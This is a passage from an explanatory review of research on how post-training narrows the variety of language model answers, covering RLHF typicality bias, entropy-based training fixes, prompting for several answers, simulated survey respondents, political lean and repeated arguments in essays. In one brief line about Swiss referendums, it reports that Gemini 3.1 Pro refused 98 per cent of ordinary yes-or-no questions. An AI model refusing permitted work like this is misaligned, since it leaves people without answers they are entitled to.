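Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for typicality, since a model trained on a huge body of text gives conventional answers higher probabilities. The last term, ε, is the same for every answer to a question and cancels out. Putting this reward into the general solution for training with a KL penalty gives

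π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Without the bias, α is 0 and the reference model's probabilities enter unchanged. With any positive α the exponent is greater than 1, so among equally useful answers the likeliest gains and all less likely ones lose ground to it. The effect resembles a low sampling temperature applied to complete answers. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, for example, the exponent is 6.7, and two equally useful answers that the reference model gave 60 and 40 per cent of the time end up at 94 and 6 per cent.

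Preference training enlarges a majority view that comes from the training text, through the reference model, and most raters need not share it. A rater with no view on razors or income inequality can still find the standard answer slightly smoother to read.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute each answer's probability. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

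These estimates, including the 0.57 used in the calculation above, shouldn't go straight into the exponent for answers longer than one token. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. It is safer to estimate the effect from the raters' behaviour. For each standard deviation by which one answer was more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. With a β of 0.1, training would raise that factor to the tenth power, so a modest preference among raters could become a factor of 33 to 47 in the finished assistant.

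It is less certain that raters' preference for familiar text is a bias. Matching answers on correctness doesn't control for clarity or organisation, and a base model probably gives clear, well-organised answers a higher probability too. If so, raters were rewarding real quality, and the estimated α overstates their preference for familiar text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four other preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. This shows that the pattern is widespread, but the comparison didn't control for correctness, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

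A more accurate reward model would not remove the effect. The model is trained to predict which answer raters will choose, so if they choose the familiar one more often, a perfect predictor gives it a correspondingly higher score. More ratings of the same kind would only measure the habit more precisely. Developers would have to change the ratings or correct the scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending methods that other researchers have used to correct reward models for favouring long answers or particular styles. But familiarity is hard to separate from merit, and subtracting the whole typicality term could also penalise clear writing. The problem may extend beyond wording, since some reward models also favour common arguments.

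Neither mechanism explains the variety that a model loses before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of this loss in the Olmo 3 family of open models, and that the amount depends on the data.

### Separating variety from the reference model

Preference training could match the raters' shares if developers removed the reference model from the objective. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

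H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

Maximising the average reward plus H(π) makes each answer's probability proportional to e^r(y). For coffee and tea, that restores the 80/20 split exactly.

In the experiments, though, this version sometimes produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. Perplexity, which is high when each word is hard to predict from those before it, was about 7 for OPT-1.3B after standard training and 2,344 after the new method. Nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model that has only scored real sentences scores those strings unreliably. Without a reference model, nothing else keeps the language model from producing them.

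Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers that had a reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the others. The assistants then wrote normally. The divergence between the assistants' preferences and the reward model's was 29 per cent lower than with standard training for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent lower for OPT-1.3B.

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps the reference model but gives each part of the penalty its own weight. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y), which is high when the assistant gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy H(π). The new objective is

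average reward + λ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

When λ equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. The ideal odds for two answers are now

q / (1 − q) = [q₀ / (1 − q₀)]^(β/λ) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)

A developer can therefore increase variety by raising λ without strengthening the pull toward the reference model. The table shows the majority's share for a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

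| Weight on entropy, λ | 60/40 split | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 97% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |

When λ is 1, the assistant matches the raters, apart from a small remaining influence from the reference model. For example, if the reference model gave the majority's answer nine times in ten, the 80 per cent would become 83.

The ratio λ/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, so a long reply has hundreds of chances to include an unlikely token that spoils the text. Slocum and colleagues show the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained with DPO kept repeating the same doctor's name, gender and family relationship. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also many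 strings that aren't words. Soft Preference Learning with λ at twice β gave similar variety with far fewer of these errors.

For a broader test, they trained versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations. It also beat several more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. Models trained with it were better calibrated than the DPO version on two multiple-choice tests, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right.

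Raising λ to increase variety eventually lowered quality, although the output never became mostly nonsense. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, as expected when a single method usually works. Variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10 per cent when each model had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result.

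Slocum and colleagues found that the best settings lay between ordinary training and proportional representation. According to the formula, a moderate setting still leaves a minority view with very few answers. At twice the usual weight on entropy, a view held by 20 per cent of raters appears in one answer in a thousand, compared with about one in a million under ordinary RLHF. The method can produce proportional answers in theory, but the main experiments measured how varied the answers were and didn't compare them with the opinions of a particular population.

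### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users can't retrain an assistant, but they can get more varied answers by changing the question. In Verbalized Sampling, the method named in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the user asks the model for several answers, typically five, with a probability for each. They argue that a collapsed model still gives its most likely reply, but which reply is most likely depends on the request. If the user asks for one joke about coffee, the most likely reply is the stock joke, but if the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a set of jokes that can reflect much more of what the model learned from text.

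They checked this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large public collection of web text. When asked directly for one state, models mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the method also covered more of the correct answers, and nearly everything it listed was correct.

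In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. After post-training with DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model kept about 67 per cent of its base model's variety in poems when Zhang and colleagues used the method, compared with 24 per cent when they asked directly.

Some of the gain comes from asking for more than one answer. Human judges rated how different the jokes in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for requests for a plain list, and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, so asking for probabilities as well added little. It helped more with poems, where the three averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

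Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generating five answers takes more time and computing than generating one, and that less capable models may write worse when they have to produce a structured list with probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The stated probabilities may also be inaccurate. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models' numbers are poorly calibrated.

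The method is also limited on questions of opinion, because it aims to recover the distribution that the model learned from text, which can differ widely from public opinion. Asking for several answers can reveal other views, but the percentages given with them can't replace a survey of how many people hold each view.

The method also helps only if the user or the software keeps all the answers. A program that displays only the most probable one discards the variety again. It could instead pick an answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. This step is worth doing in code because models are bad at random selection. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models meant to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. For some requests, the leading option's odds were above a million to one,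 and even a temperature of 2 would leave them above a thousand to one.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the loss of variety only by changing how a trained model generates answers. They found that switching off a model's written reasoning didn't restore variety. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who instead asked models for a distribution of answers. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, can bring out alternatives that a model can still produce but seldom does. It doesn't add variety to the default answers, which are what most people see.

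### Models that are too varied

Some assistants give more varied answers than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which they call the collision probability. It is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, which is 37.5 per cent for the survey on inequality. A model that always names the minimum wage has a collision probability of 100 per cent, 2.7 times the respondents' figure. A model that gives the four proposals equally often has a collision probability of 25 per cent, 0.67 times the respondents' figure. Ratios above 1 indicate mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on too few answers, and ratios below 1 indicate over-dispersion, or too much variety.

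Skobelev and colleagues tested four small assistant models on three large surveys, the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the international World Values Survey. They described a demographic group to the model and asked how that group would answer a survey question. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were too uniform. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. They also compared the structure of the models' solutions to programming problems with that of accepted human solutions. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too uniform.

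Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on people's actual survey answers and programs. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10 per cent of 1. The programming ratios also moved towards 1, whether they started above or below it. But small amounts of data could make the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered.

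Supervised fine-tuning can correct a model that gives an answer too often or too rarely because, like the original training on text, it pushes the model to give each answer as often as it appears in the examples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of training as tending to cover every common answer in the data, whereas reinforcement learning can do well by concentrating on a few high-reward answers.

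The study weakens the claim that all assistants are too uniform, since the result varied with the model and the task. It doesn't refute the account of preference training, because Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on what people said, not on choices between answers. They note that collecting more ratings would not remove the biases in preference training's objective. More ratings bring a model closer to a target that overweights the majority, while more survey answers bring it closer to the public's views.

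A model can also match the variety of a population's answers while getting the share of each opinion wrong. If it swapped the shares for the minimum wage and tax cuts, giving tax cuts 55 per cent of the time and the minimum wage 10 per cent, its collision ratio would still be exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues report separately how well the distributions fit. The remedy also requires thousands of answers from the population that the model should represent. National surveys can provide these for their own questions, but nobody has collected them for most of what people ask an assistant.

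## Answers to opinion questions, and whose majority they follow

Opinion surveys record how a specific population answered a question, so researchers can compare a model's answers with them to check directly whether it repeats the majority's view. The comparison also has practical importance because some political scientists and market researchers now question models instead of people. They give a model a persona, such as a 45-year-old Hispanic woman with a degree who supports the Democrats, and ask it to answer as that person would. They then pool the answers from hundreds of personas to estimate what the public thinks. The pooled answers, called a silicon sample, are useful only if they vary about as much as real ones.

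### Splits that models can describe but not sample

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first tested GPT-4o on made-up probabilities. They told it to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, and asked 200 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so it was clearly using the instruction. When they told it to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

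The same model accurately described the 70/30 split in a single reply. Jang and colleagues asked for descriptions in two forms, as percentages and as a list of example answers, and both came within an average total variation distance of 0.03 of the target. When they asked for one answer at a time, the average distances for eight different prompts were between 0.43 and 0.52, even though one prompt gave the model an algorithm for random selection. The lists had the right proportions, but the model wasn't drawing the answers at random. Their order was almost identical from one call to the next, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails.

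The gap grew during post-training. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from five artificial splits was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training doesn't always widen the gap. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the assistant version scored 0.540.

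These figures fit the view that preference training sharpens answers, but they don't show that it is the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning added almost as much error in OLMo 2 as DPO did. Mistral 7B's assistant version, which its developer says had no RLHF, was also much worse than its base model (0.45 against 0.20). The base models were unreliable too. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their assistant versions failed both five-option splits with unequal shares.

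GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it matters whether other models behave the same way. Jang and colleagues repeated the artificial tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3. All five described the splits almost perfectly when they listed examples. When they had to give one answer at a time, their distance from the target exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. GPT-5.4 did best, staying below 0.20 in two of its five tests. It also came closest to random when picking numbers between 1 and 100. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all of them, but GPT-5.4's most frequent number, 73, came up in only 11 per cent. At least one recent model is therefore less rigid, although its answers to survey questions may not have improved by the same amount.

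### Simulated respondents in real surveys

Surveys are a harder test than repeating percentages given in the request, which takes no knowledge of the world, because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They built 100 personas from race, sex, age, education, income and party, put each question to GPT-4o once per persona, and pooled the answers. The average distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they asked the model once, without a persona, to estimate the percentages among the public.

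They also asked five personas 20 of the questions, 50 times each. In 57 per cent of these persona-question pairs the model never varied its answer, and in 80 per cent it gave the same answer more than nine times in ten. A real person might also give the same answer 50 times, so this consistency isn't an error in itself. But a persona's six attributes describe a large group of people, and a persona that always gives one answer leaves out the members who disagree, even if more personas of the same kind are added.

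Better-matched personas didn't help. When Jang and colleagues copied the attributes of people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, pooling the personas' answers was less accurate than asking for percentages (a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.34).

Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The improvement is useful to anyone who needs a separate answer from each simulated person, but a single answer that changes with the order of the options is weak evidence of what a persona, or a model, favours.

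Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, they asked the model to answer as an individual 20 times, and separately asked it once for the group's percentages. The stated percentages were closer to the real answers in 77 per cent of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals agreed with each other far too much, while the stated percentages were slightly too spread out.

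GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include summaries of the results. The described percentages could therefore be accurate partly because the model has seen published polls. That would be a serious problem for a pollster with a new question, though not for someone who wants to know what a past survey found. Jang and colleagues also warn that nobody can check a description in advance for a population that has not been surveyed.

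A model can also describe public opinion well but answer differently from its own description. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) compared the percentages that models wrote out for a country with the probabilities they gave to the answer options when answering as a typical person from that country. On questions from the World Values Survey, the two methods gave different top answers 37 per cent of the time, averaged over three open models. Neither was clearly better at identifying the answer that most people in the country gave. The written percentages matched the public better overall because the probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options. The written percentages were slightly more spread out than people's real answers.

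Liu and colleagues propose mixing a model's written percentages with its actual answers, to keep the model's top answer first while giving the other options a realistic share. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mixture's top answer matched the model's own 95.6 per cent of the time, up from 71.6 per cent for the written percentages alone. However, the average distance from public opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture summarises a model's behaviour better but doesn't change it.

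### How flattening within groups produces stereotypes between them

A model that gives the majority answer within every group hides the people in that group who disagree. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured this with two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on policy towards unauthorised immigrants. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they", as in "they say". The researchers built 395 personas from the combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occurred in the survey, gave them to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and recorded the probability of each answer.

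In 40 per cent of the real groups, more than 95 per cent of people gave the same answer on abortion. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama, 80 per cent of the groups were that uniform. On immigration, the figure was 30 per cent for the real groups and nearly 100 per cent for three of the four models. The real groups probably agree less than these figures indicate, so the gap between them and the models is likely even larger. The 395 groups had an average of only 16 respondents each, from a total of 6,475, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous.

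Li and colleagues suggest that models give a group's most common answer because training rewards accurate guesses, and that answer is the best guess about an unknown member of the group. Their results show how a test that counts matches with individual people can reward this. On immigration, GPT-4's answers matched those of people in the same group 55 per cent of the time, while a perfectly representative set of answers would have matched only 45 per cent. But the explanation doesn't work for the first stage of training, which rewards a model for giving each possible continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs. It fits post-training better, and all the models they tested had been through post-training.

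Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, seem at first to contradict this picture. They found that models exaggerate the differences between groups instead of smoothing them out. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. Their measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the variation in answers that membership of a group explains:

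η² = variation between groups / total variation

The share of variation in answers that group membership explains ranges from 0 per cent, when knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 100 per cent, when the group determines it. Americans' political views explain only about 1.5 per cent of the real variation in their confidence in banks, but explained up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. On whether men should be the earners while women look after the home, they explain about 10 per cent of the real variation and 60 to 69 per cent of the simulated variation.

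A small calculation shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and a model assigns every member their group's most common answer.

| Case | Group 1, yes | Group 2, yes | Overall, yes | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with different majorities, people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Groups with different majorities, model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
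| Groups with the same majority, people | 80% | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Groups with the same majority, model | 100% | 100% | 100% | no variation left |

In the first case, a slight difference between the groups becomes a complete division, but the average over the whole population still matches the public exactly and so would not reveal the problem. In the second case, a real difference of 20 points disappears. Both times, the model has removed the minority within each group, which creates a stereotype when the groups' majorities disagree and erases a difference when they agree. That may be why other researchers have reported the opposite of what Chen's team found. Li and colleagues cite work by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) in which simulated groups differed much less than real ones.

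Exaggerating real majorities can't explain all the errors, because it would usually leave the groups in their real order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 per cent of the US comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. Some of those mistakes are due to chance, since the researchers simulated only about 100 people per question and many real groups barely differ. Others seem to reflect mistaken ideas about the groups. For example, on whether people should provide for themselves or the government should provide for them, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than five points, while the simulated ones differed by 74.

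Li and colleagues' abortion results also suggest that GPT-4 links being religious too closely with opposing abortion. When the personas specified only sex, race and education, the model's leading answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion by choice, as 49.9 per cent of the survey's respondents said. When the personas also specified religion, its leading answer was that abortion should be allowed only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which only 22.6 per cent of respondents chose. In a real survey, dividing the respondents into finer groups doesn't change the overall total for each answer.

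Asking for percentages solves only part of this problem. With Sonnet 4.6, it brought the overall spread of answers much closer to the real one in both surveys, but group membership still explained too much of the variation, by a median of about 10 percentage points. This median is a better guide to the typical error than the banks example, which was among the most extreme. Greater capability did not prevent the error, as the larger Claude model exaggerated group differences more than the smaller one.

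Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a table of the most common answers among real people with the same characteristics. The table predicted individuals' answers correctly 59 per cent of the time on the US survey, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39 per cent of the time, while the models were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time when asked for a single answer. A researcher who already has survey data on a question would do better to use it than to simulate the respondents.

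### Whose opinions models express

Since 2023, researchers have studied whose views a model's answers resemble when it has no persona. Santurkar and colleagues (*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, 2023) compared models' answers to Pew questions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States, and found that the models matched some groups better than others. Barmettler (*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 2026) cites the study as evidence that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of liberal people with higher incomes. Durmus and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions and answers from the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys abroad.

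A model's percentages can closely match a population's opinions because the population is divided and the model is vague, even if the two don't agree on which answer is best. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages written by an OLMo 3.1 model, Mongolia came second, although the model had read almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's percentages, which was enough for a high score.

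More recent work has focused on politics, and most of it places assistants left of centre. Barmettler's review describes this lean in dozens of models in several countries, but also exceptions by topic, such as a 2024 study in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order. Evaluations disagree about Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

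The lean could come from the training data or from later training to follow instructions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes work by Ceron and colleagues (2025), who classified the political content of models' training data and found that most of it leaned left. If so, a left-leaning answer would match the majority view in the documents. But Barmettler cites another study in which base models started near the centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. Each finding may hold for different models, and neither is strong evidence of what the public thinks.

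Many of these studies make a model choose between agreeing and disagreeing, which ordinary users seldom do. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that an assistant wrote balanced text in reply to all 84 of its political prompts, and argues that the progressive answers in multiple-choice tests may be defaults that appear only when a model has to pick a side. That is a reasonable objection to the tests, but models in general don't show the same balance. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) used millions of realistic requests for help with writing in *IssueBench*, and the models' texts were closer to the positions of US Democrats than to those of Republicans, as *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports.

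In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) tested whether models keep to a position at all. The HardChoices dataset covers major issues with serious arguments on both sides. Models rarely claimed to be neutral on these issues and often gave incoherent answers, but they could agree strongly with a position when they took one. If a model's answers to related questions conflict, it makes little sense to ask which population they represent, and a user who sees only one confident reply cannot tell that there is a conflict.

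### Models' votes in Swiss referendums

A model that leans left doesn't necessarily depart from the majority, because most of the public may side with the left on some issues. Checking this requires comparing the model's answers with public decisions one at a time, which is possible in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 proposals that went to a vote between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. The main comparison used German summaries and a temperature of 0. It covered eight models after excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98 per cent of the questions.

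GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes and Grok 4.20 in only 29. Four of the eight models agreed with the voters less than three-quarters of the time. Even when the winning side had more than 60 per cent of the vote, Grok went against the result about a quarter of the time. "Repeats the majority belief" describes these models poorly if the majority means the national electorate.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score isn't good evidence that its views match those of Swiss voters, because its training data may have included the results of many of these votes. A model could also get a perfect score by giving the majority's answer every time, even in the closest vote, where the winning side had only 50.4 per cent. Barmettler's test took one answer per question, so it can't show how often the models would have given the other answer.

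The same study shows how much a model's apparent politics depends on the test. Barmettler also gave 66 models a questionnaire of 67 policy questions that Swiss candidates answer before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models stood to the left of the parliament's centre. The leading models from 19 developers' families agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than politicians of the same party did (88.6 per cent). The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties on the referendums.

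Barmettler concludes that a political lean measured with abstract questions may not carry over to concrete decisions. This may be right, but the shift may have other causes. The questionnaire had four possible answers, while the referendums had two. If the models remembered the referendum results, they would also agree more with parties that tended to be on the winning side. The safest conclusion is that a model's score on a political quiz should not be used to predict its position on a specific law.

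Two models seemed to follow neither left nor right. Grok voted no in 94 per cent of the referendums and Mistral Large in 83 per cent, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler reads this as an aversion to change, since a no vote usually keeps the law as it is. But the design can't separate that from a preference for the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes-or-no question ties each judgment to one word in one printed position, and that models often give inconsistent answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Mistral also gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages for only half of the votes, against 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.

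### A preference for policies that already exist

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested the aversion to change more directly in an experiment. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom and equality, each involving some harm to the climate. In one, a political adviser asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions the turbines save by 1 per cent. A chatbot advised against the pause, but when the pause was already in force and the adviser asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

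The researchers presented every dilemma as both a new plan and an existing one, and varied the cost from 1 to 100 per cent. They gave all 4,800 versions to six chatbots, and a separate model sorted the 28,800 answers. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation, so the pattern seems to be widely shared.

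The policy experiment doesn't show that chatbots follow majority opinion, although the University of Waterloo's announcement, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), says they are more likely to recommend "what is common or popular". The experiment changed only which side was already in place, not public opinion about birds and wind turbines. If the chatbots had been following majority opinion, their advice should have stayed the same. Existing policies can be unpopular and new ones popular, so a model that recommends keeping whatever policy is in force will match public opinion in some cases and contradict it in others.

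The parts of the study that relate more closely to popularity gave weaker results. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose previous car was electric, but the researchers call this finding tentative, and it concerns the user's own past choice rather than what most people choose. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of a preference for the status quo, and 40 per cent of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan.

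People also tend to prefer leaving things as they are, so some of this caution could have come from human writing or human raters, but it may be stronger in models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study of moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Yes-or-no wording also swayed the models in a way that it did not sway people. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. A user can also describe the same choice twice, once with each option already in place, and give little weight to the recommendation if it changes.

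## The range of claims and arguments in longer answers

Most people ask assistants open questions and get several paragraphs back, rather than a choice from a fixed list. A reply about prisons or free speech may contain a position, reasons for it and a dozen factual claims, and any of these may be the same for everyone who asks. To measure how much long answers vary, researchers split them into separate arguments or claims and count the distinct ones.

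### Essays on the same debates

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. The human essays came from two American publications. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, published short pieces by several invited writers on one question. The researchers used 1,039 of these pieces, from 195 debates. They added 448 longer pieces from 61 forums in Boston Review, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. They left out questions whose answers change within about a year, because the models would have known about later events.

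Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays under three sets of instructions. In the first, a model received only the question. In the second, it had to write a set of essays that differed from one another as much as possible. In the third, it received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

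A smaller Gemini model then extracted the main argument of each essay and judged which arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. On a test set of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 per cent of the time. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Because an argument in a large group has more chances of a match, Kim and colleagues calculated the share that would be unique in samples of equal size:

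U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)

Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people write essays. Two make the same argument, and the other seven each make a different one. In a sample of five, the seven different arguments are always unique. Each of the two matching arguments is unique only if the sample leaves out the other, which happens with probability C(7, 4)/C(8, 4), or one half. The unique rate is therefore (7 + 2 × ½)/9, or 89 per cent. If five models all produce the same argument, their unique rate is 0.

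In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments when the models received only the question. In Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

One of the New York Times debates was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows some of the arguments and how many of the nine writers and five models made each one.

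| Main argument | Writers (of 9) | Models given only the question (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the pursuit of total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
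| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obsessive sterility keeps people from connecting with one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models made the same main argument, which two of the nine writers had also made. Across the New York Times debates, 77 per cent of the models' main arguments overlapped with at least one writer's.

The models' essays also expressed weaker positions. On the 97 debates with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of them were strongly for or against, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays. The size of this gap is uncertain because the labels, which a model assigned, matched a human annotator's on only 14 of 20 essays. A weaker position is not necessarily a fault, since an essay that concedes a good point to the other side may keep a qualification that a more forceful essay leaves out.

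### What a request for variety recovers

Asking for variety made each model's essays differ much more from one another. The share of unique arguments within a model's set ranged from 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 82 per cent for Gemini, a higher share than in the human writers' essays.

But a typical model gave only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct arguments that people had made, and 40 to 52 per cent of its own arguments matched nothing any writer had said. Coverage and validity, Wu and Bodhwani's two measures of a pluralistic answer, were therefore both only about half. The validity score may be too low, since a handful of writers can't think of every reasonable argument on a subject.

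Combining the five models raised coverage to 73.9 per cent. Together they recovered 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8 per cent of those that a single writer had made. The arguments they missed tended to be narrower proposals or to depend on a specific example or a writer's own framing. Asking several assistants is therefore a good way to get a wider range of arguments, though unusual ones will still be the most likely to be missing.

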